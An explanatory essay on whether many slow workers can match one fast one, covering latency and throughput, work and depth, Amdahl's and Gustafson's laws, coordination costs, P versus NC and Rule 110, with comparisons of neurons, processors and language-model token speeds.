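# Can parallel work make up for slow serial speed? Brains, chips and AI systems

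## Speed in sequence and work in parallel

A system can finish sooner by taking each step faster or by taking several steps at the same time. Serial speed is how quickly a system completes steps that must follow one another. In parallel work, many workers operate at the same time, whether they are nerve cells, circuits on a chip, copies of a program or people in a laboratory. Brains and the chips that run today's AI systems both rely heavily on parallel work. How far parallel work can make up for slow steps depends on the task.

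### Latency and throughput

"Fast" can mean low latency or high throughput. Latency is the time from the start of one operation to its result. Throughput is the total work finished per unit of time by all workers. Adding workers can raise throughput without reducing latency.

Suppose a bakery has an oven that holds one loaf and bakes it in 40 minutes. The oven's latency is 40 minutes and its throughput is one and a half loaves an hour. If the baker installs ten such ovens, throughput rises to 15 loaves an hour, but a customer who orders a single loaf still waits 40 minutes. If the baker instead buys one large oven that holds 30 loaves and takes an hour to bake them, throughput doubles to 30 loaves an hour, but the customer waits 20 minutes longer.

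Computer graphics involves the same choice. A game that redraws the screen 30 times a second has about 33 milliseconds for each picture, which contains millions of pixels. Only the time to finish the whole picture matters, so a graphics chip can be slow on each pixel if it handles enough of them at once. In a spreadsheet that keeps a running balance, however, each line depends on the balance from the line above, so the user has to wait for the whole chain. Only lower latency per line or a cleverer method shortens that wait.

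### Work and depth

Whether extra workers help therefore depends on which steps need the results of which others. Computer scientists draw this as a dependency graph, with a point for each step and an arrow from each step to any step that needs its result. Course notes from the University of Washington define work as the number of points in the graph, which determines the running time with one worker, and depth as the length of the longest path along the arrows, which determines the running time with unlimited workers.

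Suppose a job has 12 steps, A to L, and each takes one minute. Steps A to F need nothing and can all start at once. G needs A and B, H needs C and D, and I needs E and F. J needs G and H, while K needs H and I. The last step, L, needs both J and K. The work is 12. The longest chain, for instance A, G, J, L, has four steps, so the depth is 4. The best possible schedules come out as follows:

| Workers | Minutes to finish | Speed-up over one worker |
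|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 7 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 4 or 5 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 3.0 |

Adding a fourth and a fifth worker saves no time, because the graph is wide at the start and narrow at the end, and most of the crew stands idle while J, K and L finish. Six workers need four minutes, and adding more doesn't shorten that. A single worker who is three times as fast also needs four minutes, and one who is four times as fast needs three, which no crew of ordinary workers can match.

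In general, a job with work W and depth D takes p workers at least W/p steps and also at least D steps. The largest speed-up that any number of workers can give is W/D, which is 3 here. Amdahl's law gives a similar limit based on the share of a job's running time that cannot be divided among workers.

Depth depends on the method as well as the task. Adding 1,024 numbers with a running total takes 1,023 additions, each of which must wait for the one before it. Adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the pair sums in pairs, and so on, also takes 1,023 additions but has a depth of only 10. With enough workers, the second method finishes about 100 times faster.

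### Transistors, clock cycles, cores and GPUs

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. A modern chip has billions of them, wired into circuits that store, compare and add numbers. A clock signal, which rises and falls at a fixed rate, keeps these circuits in step. One rise and fall is a clock cycle, and clock speed is the number of cycles per second. A 3 gigahertz chip runs three billion cycles per second, each lasting a third of a billionth of a second. During a cycle, some of the switches flip and the wires settle to their new values. If the next cycle began before they had settled, the results would be wrong, so settling time is one of the limits on clock speed.

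A processor core is the part of a chip that reads a list of instructions and carries them out. The central processing unit (CPU) of an ordinary computer has a modest number of elaborate cores. To make each core finish one list of instructions quickly, designers use much of the chip's area for small, fast memories close to the core and for circuits that predict which instructions will come next and start them early. A graphics processing unit (GPU) leaves out much of this hardware and fills the space with simpler arithmetic units. Each runs a single list of instructions more slowly, but together they finish far more. GPUs now do most of the computing for AI.

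Parallel processors can be much faster when a task suits them. On eight CPU cores, AMBER, a program that simulates the motion of molecules, could simulate 0.06 billionths of a second of motion per day for a model of about 25,000 atoms. On a GPU from 2010, it could simulate 1.04 billionths of a second per day, about 17 times as much. The forces on the atoms at any one instant are largely separate calculations, so the GPU could do many of them at once.

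TU Berlin's *GPU Architecture for the Programmer* lists 16,896 cores for the H100, a GPU that Nvidia makes for AI and scientific work, but warns that the raw count is misleading. It instead multiplies the number of cores by the clock speed and the operations per cycle. At an illustrative 2 gigahertz and one operation per cycle, the H100 would complete about 34 trillion operations a second, but only if memory could supply the data in time, which it cannot do for most scientific programs. What Nvidia calls a core is also closer to a single arithmetic unit than to a CPU core. *Nvidia's B200*, from Chips and Cheese, compares CPU cores with a larger block that Nvidia calls a streaming multiprocessor. The B200, the H100's successor, has 148 of these. It joins two large pieces of silicon into one GPU, which gives it more units working in parallel than the H100, at similar clock speeds.

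Clock speed is an unreliable guide to which of even two CPUs is faster, because cores differ in how much they do per cycle. In 2001 Steve Jobs, then head of Apple, showed an audience an 867-megahertz PowerPC chip finishing a task in 45 seconds while a 1.7-gigahertz Pentium 4 took 82. Apple sold the PowerPC machine and chose the task, so the test wasn't fair, but a chip with a slower clock can still be faster. Engineers therefore also measure single-thread performance, or how fast one core runs one stream of instructions.

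### Layers, forward passes and tokens

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values, called weights, adds up the products and passes the results on. The sums within a layer are mostly independent, so a GPU can compute thousands of them at once. The layers have to run in order, since each needs the output of the one before. One run of data through all the layers is called a forward pass.

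A language model is a neural network that reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. It can read all the tokens of a question in one forward pass through its layers, but it normally writes its answer one token per pass because each new token depends on those before it. A model with 80 layers that writes 1,000 tokens therefore sends data through 80,000 layers in a row. This makes the answer as a whole deep, in the terms used above, even though the work inside each layer is wide.

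This is why people who run these models watch two kinds of speed. JAX's *All About Transformer Inference*, a guide by Google authors, points out that only throughput matters during training, but a company serving the model to users must also consider how soon the first token appears and how quickly the rest follow. One forward pass can serve many users together, producing one new token for every conversation in the batch, as the chip research center imec explains in *What is your GPU*.

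Databricks' *LLM inference performance engineering best practices* notes that at 100 milliseconds per token, a user receives 10 tokens a second, or about 450 words a minute, which is faster than most people read. A server that kept that pace for 16 users at once would have a throughput of 160 tokens a second, but no single answer would arrive any sooner. In practice, raising throughput with larger batches tends to make each user wait longer per token.

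### Two questions about speed

For some jobs, such as the 12-step job, no number of slow workers can match one fast worker. For others, such as coloring the dots of a picture, a thousand slow workers are nearly as good as one worker who is a thousand times as fast. Most tasks that people care about lie somewhere between, and finding out where takes measurement as well as mathematics.

There is some reason to think that the speed of a single processor core is improving more slowly than it used to. Intel's Pentium ran at 100 megahertz in 1995 and a Pentium 4 reached 3 gigahertz in 2002, a thirtyfold rise in seven years. In 2024 the highest clock speed of any chip on general sale was 6.2 gigahertz, reached only in bursts, which was about double the 2002 speed. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing steeply over those 22 years. Engineers attribute the slowdown mainly to the end of Dennard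 scaling, the rule by which smaller transistors ran faster without producing more heat per unit of area. However, clock speed is only part of single-thread performance, so these figures alone do not prove that cores have stopped getting faster.

With enough workers, and ignoring the time they spend passing results to one another, a job takes its depth (the number of steps in its longest chain) multiplied by the time per step. If engineers can keep shortening the step, even the longest chain gets quicker every year, and the limits of parallel work matter less. If they cannot, they can add workers until the job reaches that minimum time, or find a method that needs fewer steps in sequence, such as adding numbers in pairs. When neither the step time nor the depth can be reduced, more hardware cannot bring the time below that minimum.

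### Neurons and chips

Much of the interest in this subject comes from comparing brains with computers. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the peak rate of a neuron, or nerve cell, at about 200 firings a second and the speed of a modern processor at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. He concluded that the brain has to rely on doing a massive amount of work in parallel. The passage appears in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

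His figure for neurons is a little low for the fastest cells. *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2016) reports recordings from 92 neurons in slices of brain tissue that surgeons had removed from patients, most of whom had epilepsy. The researchers chose a type of cell specialized for rapid firing and increased the current to each one until its signals began to fail. The cells reached 338 firings a second on average over half a second, and the fastest reached about 640. The correction hardly matters here, since it only lowers the ratio from ten million to about six million.

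It is much less certain what the ratio means for the speed of thought, which also depends on how many ticks a thought takes in sequence. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a deliberately generous allowance of 1,000 transistor operations in sequence for each firing of a neuron. Transistors switch billions of times a second and neurons fire about a hundred times, so even with that allowance a machine could think 10,000 times as fast as a person. The supplement presents this as an illustration of what physics permits, not an estimate of what a full simulation of a neuron would take. The calculation also covers only the steps done in sequence. It assumes that the machine has enough circuits to do the work of all the brain's neurons at once, and that data can travel between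 them in time.

Existing AI systems are far below that pace. Artificial Analysis, in *Claude Fable 5.1*, measured a leading model that Anthropic released in September 2026 at 55 to 69 tokens a second, depending on the setting. At that rate, a 2-gigahertz chip goes through about 30 million clock cycles per token. According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, people a few years ago considered 10 tokens a second fast enough, which is about as fast as a person reads. Fable 5.1 is therefore perhaps six times as fast as a reader, on hardware that cycles millions of times as fast as a neuron. Companies that serve models can run them faster still, at a higher cost per token.

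The brain's figures are just as hard to compare. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an estimate by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister that the senses take in about a billion bits a second (a bit is one yes-or-no choice), while all of a person's behavior expresses about 10. By that estimate, tens of billions of neurons, many of them active at once, produce only about 10 such choices a second. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski accept that such a limit appears to hold for deliberate thought, but argue that the estimate leaves out the unconscious control of movement, which they say uses most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of the information.

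## How many slower workers match one faster worker

Suppose one fast worker can finish a job in an hour, and other workers are ten times slower. Ten slow workers can do as many steps per hour as the fast one, but only if all ten stay busy the whole time. Whenever one of them has to work alone, that part of the job takes ten times as long as it would take the fast worker, so the crew needs extra workers to make up the lost time on the rest. How many it needs depends on the serial fraction, which is the share of a single worker's total time on the job that goes to parts a crew cannot divide.

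### Amdahl's law

Let the job take one worker one unit of time, and let s be the serial fraction. With N equal workers, the serial part still takes s. The rest takes (1 − s)/N if the workers share it evenly. The crew is therefore faster than one worker by this factor:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

This is Amdahl's law. As N grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks toward zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s. If 1% of the job is serial, 100 workers are about 50 times as fast as one, 1,000 workers are about 91 times as fast, and the speed-up stays below 100 times however many workers are added.

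The law is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, although Amdahl (1967) contains no equation. The paper argued against building computers out of many processors. Amdahl reported that about 40% of the instructions in working programs went on "data management housekeeping", that this share had barely changed in ten years, and that the work seemed to be sequential. He thought specialists might halve the share but would probably never cut it to a third of its size, so parallel machines could run at most five to seven times as fast as a single processor. He concluded that effort spent on parallel speed was wasted unless sequential speed rose by nearly as much. According to HPCwire's *Gene Amdahl a personal tribute* (2015), his conference slides included the formula, and Willis Ware named it "Amdahl's law" three years later in a report for the research organization RAND.

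The formula has held up better than the 40% figure. HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015) notes that programs now achieve much larger speed-ups than Amdahl expected. The serial fraction varies between programs, and programmers can estimate it by timing a program on different numbers of processors. *Inside madupite* (2025) does this for a program that solves planning problems with uncertain outcomes. On an artificial problem with 100,000 possible states, the timings fitted a serial fraction of about 5%, which limits the speed-up to about 20 times.

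### The break-even number

Now let each worker be k times slower than the fast one. Every part of the job takes k times as long, so N slow workers need k × (s + (1 − s)/N) units of time, while the fast worker needs one. Setting the two equal and solving for N gives the number of slow workers that match the fast one:

N = k(1 − s) / (1 − ks)

The slow crew spends ks on the serial part, and the denominator is the time it has left for everything else. If ks reaches 1, the serial part alone takes the crew as long as the whole job takes the fast worker. The formula therefore has a solution only if k is below 1/s. The table gives the number of slow workers needed, rounded up to whole workers:

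| Each worker is slower by | Serial fraction 0.1% | Serial fraction 1% | Serial fraction 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 times | 11 | 11 | 19 |
| 50 times | 53 | 99 | No number is enough |
| 90 times | 99 | 891 | No number is enough |
| 100 times | 111 | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 1,000 times | No number is enough | No number is enough | No number is enough |

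If 1% of the work is serial, making up for a tenfold slowdown takes 11 workers, only one more than simple division gives. A fiftyfold slowdown takes 99, because the serial part uses up half the available time and the workers have to do the rest twice as fast. A ninetyfold slowdown takes 891, and no number of workers can make up for a hundredfold slowdown.

Close to the limit, the number of workers needed is also very sensitive to the serial fraction. If the workers are 90 times slower, it takes 470 of them to match the faster worker when the serial fraction is 0.9%, and 8,901 when it is 1.1%. Few people know the serial fraction of a real job that precisely, so near the limit the formula is more useful for identifying that a crew may fail than for predicting how many workers it needs.

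Data centers run into the same limit at much smaller slowdowns. In *Brawny cores still beat wimpy cores, most of the time* (2010), Urs Hölzle, then a senior vice president at Google, considered a one-second web request that spends half its time on serial computing. On cores three times slower, the serial half-second becomes a second and a half, and the request takes two seconds. Even if extra cores reduced the other half-second to nothing, the request would still take longer than the original one second. Programmers would have to rewrite the serial part, which often costs more than the cheaper hardware saves. As a rule of thumb, Hölzle considered slow cores hard to justify once they were more than about two times slower than good ordinary ones.

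Amdahl's formula assumes that all the workers are alike. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) criticizes this assumption because modern computing devices mix several kinds of processing unit. A mixed crew can get around the break-even limit. Suppose a fast worker, who could finish a job alone in 1 unit of time, does the serial 1%, and 1,000 workers who are 100 times slower share the rest. The job then takes 0.01 + 0.099 units, so the mixed crew is about nine times as fast as the fast worker alone. Without the fast worker, the same 1,000 need 1.1 units, more than the fast worker needs alone. The mixed crew's speed-up over the fast worker still cannot exceed 1/s.

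### The same limit in work and depth

Few jobs split neatly into a part for one worker and a part that any number can share. The 12-step job in the first section, for example, can use fewer and fewer workers as it goes on. Work W and depth D describe such jobs more exactly than a serial fraction does.

A crew can be at most W/D times as fast as one of its members, so slow workers can match a worker k times as fast only if k is at most W/D. Course notes from NYU call W/D the parallelism of the computation.

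To work out how many workers are enough, a manager needs an upper bound on the finishing time as well as the limit on k. Brent's *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974) proved that N workers can always finish within D + (W − D)/N steps, slightly less than W/N + D. The proof starts from the schedule that an unlimited crew would follow, which has D rounds. N workers can finish a round of m steps in m/N steps, rounded up. The rounding adds less than one step per round, and so less than D in total.

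In the earlier example of adding 1,024 numbers in pairs, Brent's bound gives a maximum of 20 steps for 100 workers. They need 18, because the first three rounds take six, three and two steps and the other seven take one each.

Workers can do this well without careful planning. A schedule is "greedy" if no worker stands idle while a step is ready, and lecture slides from MIT (2024) prove that any greedy schedule takes at most W/N + D. When all N workers are busy, they finish N steps at once, which can happen at most W/N times. Otherwise, they do every step that is ready, which shortens the longest remaining chain by one and can happen at most D times. No schedule can take less than W/N or less than D, so a greedy one takes at most twice as long as the best possible.

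Brent's bound limits the slow crew's time to at most k(D + (W − D)/N). Setting this equal to the fast worker's time, W, gives N = k(W − D)/(W − kD), which is the earlier break-even formula with D/W in place of the serial fraction. That many workers are enough to match the fast one, but sometimes fewer would do. For the 12-step job with workers half as fast, the formula gives four, although three are enough.

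### When workers have to coordinate

Brent ignored the time workers spend fetching data and passing results to one another. Amdahl took such delays into account when he estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one but deliver only 1.8 times the performance, because they would sometimes try to use the same part of the memory at once. Nicol and Willard, in *Problem Size, Parallel Architecture, and Optimal Speedup*, a 1987 report for NASA, pointed out that these delays can grow so large that adding a processor makes a program slower.

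Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, describes this with a formula that he calls the universal scalability law:

speed-up = N / (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

The σ term covers the time workers spend waiting for something that only one of them can use at a time. If κ is zero, the formula is Amdahl's law, with σ as the serial fraction. The κ term covers the time workers spend keeping their information consistent. The formula assumes that every pair of workers has to exchange data, and N workers form N(N − 1)/2 pairs.

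The running time is then roughly 1/N + σ + κN. As the crew grows, the first term falls and the last one rises, so there is a size beyond which each new worker delays the job. The peak comes at N = √((1 − σ)/κ). With σ at 1% and κ at one ten-thousandth, it comes at about 100 workers:

| Workers | Speed-up under Amdahl's law | Speed-up with coordination costs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| 30 | 23 | 22 |
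| 100 | 50 | 34 |
| 300 | 75 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.0 |

In this example, 1,000 workers are no faster than ten. Matching one fast worker also takes more slow workers than it would under Amdahl's law alone. It takes 12 instead of 11 if they are ten times slower, and 56 instead of 43 if they are 30 times slower. If they are 34 times slower, no number of them can match the fast worker, whereas under Amdahl's law alone, enough workers can make up for any slowdown below 100 times.

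The number of workers at which speed-up peaks depends on how they communicate. Gunther's model assumes that every pair of workers exchanges data, which is not true of every job. If workers instead pass results up a tree, as when they add numbers in pairs, communication time grows only with the number of levels in the tree. With a serial fraction of 1% and a communication time per level of one ten-thousandth of the single-worker run time, the peak moves out to nearly 7,000 workers and a speed-up of about 88. Gunther's *How to Quantify Scalability* recommends estimating the model's two constants from at least half a dozen measurements of the real system, and warns that they do not show which part of the system to fix. Gunther compares his κ term to Brooks's law, the observation that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which raises the question of whether research teams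 behave the same way.

A job split among many workers also has to wait for the slowest one. In Hölzle's example, each part of a request has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a delay, and the request is complete only when every part is. With ten parts, about 1% of requests are late. With 1,000 parts, 63% are late if the delays are independent. Hölzle wrote that virtually all of them would be, but even 63% is far too many for a service that has to respond quickly.

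### Gustafson's reply

Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size as the number of workers grows. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people hardly ever use computers that way. When engineers get a machine with more processors, they simulate a bridge or an airflow in finer detail and wait about as long as before. He therefore held the running time fixed and asked how much more work the machine could do in that time.

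Suppose a run on N processors spends a share s′ of its time on serial parts. One processor would need s′ + (1 − s′)N times as long to do the same work, which gives Gustafson's law:

scaled speed-up = N − (N − 1)s′

This grows linearly with N, without limit, as long as the serial parts, such as loading the program and reading its input, take about the same time however large the problem is. The serial fraction then shrinks as the problem grows.

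Gustafson worked at Sandia National Laboratories, on a machine with 1,024 processors. Three programs there had serial shares of 0.4% to 0.8% and speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021. These shares are fractions of the run time on 1,024 processors, while Amdahl's formula uses the serial fraction of the run time on one processor. On one processor, the parallel part would take 1,024 times as long and the serial part would take the same time, so a serial share of 0.4% becomes about four parts per million. Amdahl's formula then gives a speed-up of 1,020, whereas using 0.4% directly gives only about 200. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* makes the general point that the two formulas are one law with two definitions of the serial share.

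The Sandia team also tested the programs, which simulated waves, an unstable fluid and a beam under stress, on problems of fixed size, small enough for one processor. Gustafson, Montry and Benner (1988) report in *Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube* that 1,024 processors solved these 502 to 637 times as fast as one. When the team enlarged the problems in proportion to the number of processors, the speed-up was 1,009 to 1,020. This second range is partly calculated from the time the processors lost to communication and waiting, because the largest problems did not fit in one processor's memory.

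The lower range applies when slower workers have to match a fast one on a given job. A single processor 700 times as fast as one of Sandia's would have solved the original problem sooner than all 1,024 together, but would have taken longer than them on the enlarged one. Gustafson answered people who doubted that such machines were worth building by showing that many processors can do far more work in the same time, but he did not show that they can finish the same task correspondingly sooner.

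Engineers call these two goals weak and strong scaling. Doubling the processors solves a problem twice as large in the same time under weak scaling, and the same problem in half the time under strong scaling (Swinburne, 2024, *ParSplice*). Simulations of molecules do very well at weak scaling and poorly at strong scaling. More processors can handle more atoms, but each step covers about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) and has to start from the positions the previous step produced.

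Biologists often cannot benefit from simulating more atoms, because the protein they are studying has a fixed number and they want to see it move for longer. *Redesigning GROMACS Halo Exchange* (2025), on a widely used program for such simulations, concludes that reducing the time per step remains the main way to improve performance. *LAMMPS-KOKKOS* (2025) reports how fast the steps can run on some of the world's largest supercomputers. With up to 8,192 nodes (separate computers linked into one machine), two of its three test simulations reached about 1,000 steps a second regardless of the number of atoms, and the third never exceeded 100. At 1,000 steps a second, with each step covering one femtosecond, simulating one millisecond of motion would take about 32 years. The method that Swinburne discusses instead reduces the number of steps that must run one after another, by generating pieces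 of the motion in parallel and splicing them together.

Larger problems can also have longer chains. *Limits on parallelism in the numerical solution of linear PDEs*, a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argues that enlarging a simulation of this kind usually increases its running time, however many processors are available. In a typical wave simulation, for example, halving the spacing of a flat grid quadruples the number of points and requires time steps half as long. Four times as many processors can keep the running time per step constant, but the simulation needs twice as many steps.

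The same distinction applies to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models the serial fraction as the part of a task that is new enough to need a person's judgment. More agents let that person finish more routine tasks in a day, but do not shorten the new part of any one task. The paper tests this model in simulations built on the same assumptions, so it does not show how large the new part is in real work.

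Gustafson's reply therefore helps more when people want many answers than when they want one particular answer. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. Many easy puzzles and one hard puzzle may take the same total work, but extra workers speed up only the easy puzzles. Some problems may have no method that avoids a long chain of steps that must be done in order.

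### One fast worker can take turns

One worker who is N times as fast can replace N slow workers on any job. The fast worker does one step for each slow worker in turn, and finishes the round in the time a slow worker takes to do a single step. This is the one-worker case of the turn-taking in Brent's proof. It works however the steps depend on one another, because the fast worker keeps to the slow workers' schedule.

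Many slow workers can match one fast worker only if the job has enough steps that can run at the same time. If each step depends on the one before it, 1,000 slow workers are no faster than one of them. So if a fast worker and a slow crew can do the same number of steps per second, the fast worker never finishes later and often finishes sooner. For the same reason, a program written as one list of instructions gains nothing from a second core, so programmers had to restructure such programs to benefit from the shift to chips with several cores.

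Taking turns can slow the fast worker down, however, because it has to keep track of everything the slow workers would have remembered. A processor that runs out of room for this in its small, fast memories must fetch it from the main memory, which doesn't respond any sooner to a faster core. *Amdahl's law in reverse* compares one core at 3 gigahertz with four cores at 750 megahertz. Suppose a job takes one slow core a second, half of it spent waiting for memory. The fast core cuts the computing to an eighth of a second but still waits half a second. If the job divides evenly, the four slow cores wait at the same time and finish in a quarter of a second, two and a half times as fast as the single fast core.

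This is consistent with the turn-taking argument, which applies when every part of a step gets faster, including the trip to memory. Designers can also recover some of the loss by having a fast core fetch data early, if it can predict what the program will need, or work on another list of instructions while it waits. The slow cores keep their advantage mainly when a program jumps around its memory unpredictably and still has plenty to do in parallel.

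The fast worker also uses more energy. Hölzle's rough rule is that a processor running k times slower uses about k² times less power. By that rule, ten cores at a tenth of the speed would together use a tenth of the power of one fast core. If 1% of the work is serial, it takes eleven slow cores to match the fast one, and they would use 11% of its power. The rule is unlikely to hold exactly over so wide a range, but even a much smaller saving gives designers a reason to use many slow cores wherever the job allows it.

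## Problems whose steps must be done in order

A better method can sometimes shorten a long chain of steps, as adding numbers in pairs does. A problem is serial in a stronger sense if every practical method for solving it contains a long chain. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources they need, defines this idea precisely. Researchers believe many everyday problems are serial in this sense, but nobody has proved it for any problem that one computer can solve in reasonable time.

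### A chain that workers can shorten

The running balance from the first section looks serial, yet a crew can fill in all the lines in a few rounds. In round 1, every line adds the number one place above it. In round 2, every line adds the new number two places above it, then in round 3 four places above, and so on. With eight entries, three rounds are enough:

| Line | Entry | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
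|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 6 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 17 |
| 7 | −3 | 3 | 8 | 14 |
| 8 | 2 | −1 | 6 | 16 |

Each round doubles the number of entries a line covers, so n lines take about log₂ n rounds, which is 10 rounds for 1,024 lines and 20 for a million. For 1,024 lines, the method takes 9,217 additions, while a simple running total takes 1,023, so the method is faster only with ten or more workers.

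The method works because workers can group the additions however they like, so one can add up lines 5 to 8 before anyone knows the balance at line 4. The same method shortens any chain in which each step passes on very little information. Suppose a machine is always in one of three states. For any stretch of its steps, a worker can make a three-entry table giving the final state for each possible starting state. Workers can then combine the tables for two adjacent stretches into one, so the number of steps each table covers can double every round, as it did with the sums.

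### Shallow circuits

Computer scientists usually describe parallel methods as circuits. A circuit here is a dependency graph in which each point is a gate that computes AND, OR or NOT of one or two bits. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is defined as before.

A problem belongs to the class NC if circuits can solve it for every input length n, with size growing no faster than a fixed power of n and depth no faster than a fixed power of log n. For a million input bits, log n is about 20 and its square is about 400, so these circuits can be very shallow. A superscript gives the power of log n, so depth is proportional to log n in NC¹ and to its square in NC².

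The class TC also allows majority gates, which take any number of inputs and output 1 if most of them are 1. The depth of a TC⁰ circuit does not grow with n. A tree of ordinary gates can compute a majority in depth proportional to log n, so NC and TC contain the same problems overall, although a problem may be at a different level in each.

P is the class of problems that one computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n. Every problem in NC is also in P, because one computer can compute all the gates one at a time. Most researchers believe that some problems in P are not in NC, meaning that they have no shallow circuits of reasonable size.

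The main candidates are the P-complete problems. The best known is the circuit value problem, in which the task is to find a circuit's output from its description and input values. One processor can do this by evaluating the gates in order. Many processors working in parallel can do it faster if the circuit is shallow, but the circuit may be long and thin, with every gate needing the result of the one before. Any computation in P also has a polynomial-size circuit that many processors can construct quickly in parallel, so a fast parallel method for the circuit value problem would give one for every problem in P.

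A problem in P is P-complete if it has this same property, so either all P-complete problems have fast parallel methods or none does. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) gives the example of checking whether a string of symbols obeys a context-free grammar, a type of rule system used to describe programming languages. This problem is P-complete only when the grammar is part of the input. Fast parallel methods exist for any fixed grammar.

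### Rule 110

A cellular automaton is a row of cells that changes in steps according to a fixed rule. In the automaton known as Rule 110, each cell is either 1 or 0. A cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbor was 1, unless the cell and both its neighbors were all 1. Starting from a single 1, with zeros everywhere else, the first seven steps are:

| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 00000001 |
| 1 | 00000011 |
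| 2 | 00000111 |
| 3 | 00001101 |
| 4 | 00011111 |
| 5 | 00110001 |
| 6 | 01110011 |
| 7 | 11010111 |

Suppose we are given a starting row and want the value of one cell after 1,000 steps. The answer depends on a triangle of one million cell updates. Workers can compute all the cells in a row at once, but each row depends on the one before it. A team of 1,999 workers, enough for the widest row, finishes in 1,000 steps and is 1,000 times as fast as one worker. So parallel work can greatly speed up even an inherently serial problem. But researchers doubt that any feasible number of workers could cut the 1,000 steps to something like log n or its square.

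The table trick fails here because every step passes on a whole row, and a row of 1,000 cells has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns. Workers can still skip a few steps with a smaller table, because a cell's value k steps later depends on only 2k + 1 nearby cells. A table for skipping ten steps has about two million entries. Each further step quadruples the table, so skipping 20 steps takes about two trillion entries.

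Liu and colleagues argue that Rule 110 is inherently serial because it is Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row. Turing-completeness alone is not enough to show this, because the automaton might need exponentially more steps than the original computation. In 2006, Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that Rule 110 needs only polynomially more steps, which makes predicting it P-complete.

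### The conjecture in late 2026

AI systems settled several related questions in 2026, but whether P equals NC remains open. Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP on November 23. VP and VNP are classes of polynomials, and whether they differ is an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that algebraic circuits, which add and multiply numbers, could be much weaker than ordinary ones. He thinks the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

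Fortnow also mentions an older theorem that any circuit in VP, however deep, can be converted to one of polynomial size with a depth of about log² n. If the same were true of ordinary circuits, P would equal NC. Nobody knows of such a conversion for ordinary circuits, and most researchers doubt that there is one.

*Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* gives about 3.1n gates as the best lower bound on the size of ordinary circuits for any explicit problem, after decades of work. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, two mathematicians then noticed that an OpenAI paper contained the first bound that grows faster than n. The bound is for deciding whether all the items in a list are different, and it exceeds n by a factor that is a power of log n. Separating P from NC, however, requires a bound on depth, because every problem in P already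 has circuits of polynomial size.

Researchers are still finding new problems that belong to NC. One is bipartite matching, the problem of pairing everyone in one group with an acceptable partner in another. A fast parallel method has existed since the 1980s, but it relies on random numbers and has a small chance of failing. *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a proof by five researchers that a fast parallel method can work without random numbers.

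Wide agreement among experts is good but not conclusive evidence that P ≠ NC. The exponential time hypothesis, another widely used conjecture about hard problems, was disproved in October 2026. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% as a result, then raised it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues apply this theory to machine learning. They call a problem parallel if it is in TC and inherently serial if it is not, and they assume that some problems in P are inherently serial. Their Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that progress on many important machine learning problems requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computing. They expect this to hold for cellular automata, colliding particles, sequential decisions and mathematical questions.

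The argument about particles goes back to a computer made of billiard balls, which Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli designed in 1982. A ball on a given path represents a 1, its absence represents a 0, and collisions act as logic gates. A method that could predict how any arrangement of colliding balls will move could therefore evaluate any circuit. Liu and colleagues extend the argument to video. A program that tracks every object can compute the next frame from the current one, but if it loses track of an object that has moved out of view, it has to work through all the collisions since that object was last visible.

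In a sequential decision problem, an agent makes one choice after another and collects rewards along the way. Liu and colleagues construct such problems in which even a nearly optimal choice takes inherently serial computation, but they don't show how common these problems are. Learning to make good decisions also has a serial part, because the learner needs to know how an episode turns out. Running many episodes at once averages out the luck in each one but doesn't shorten any of them.

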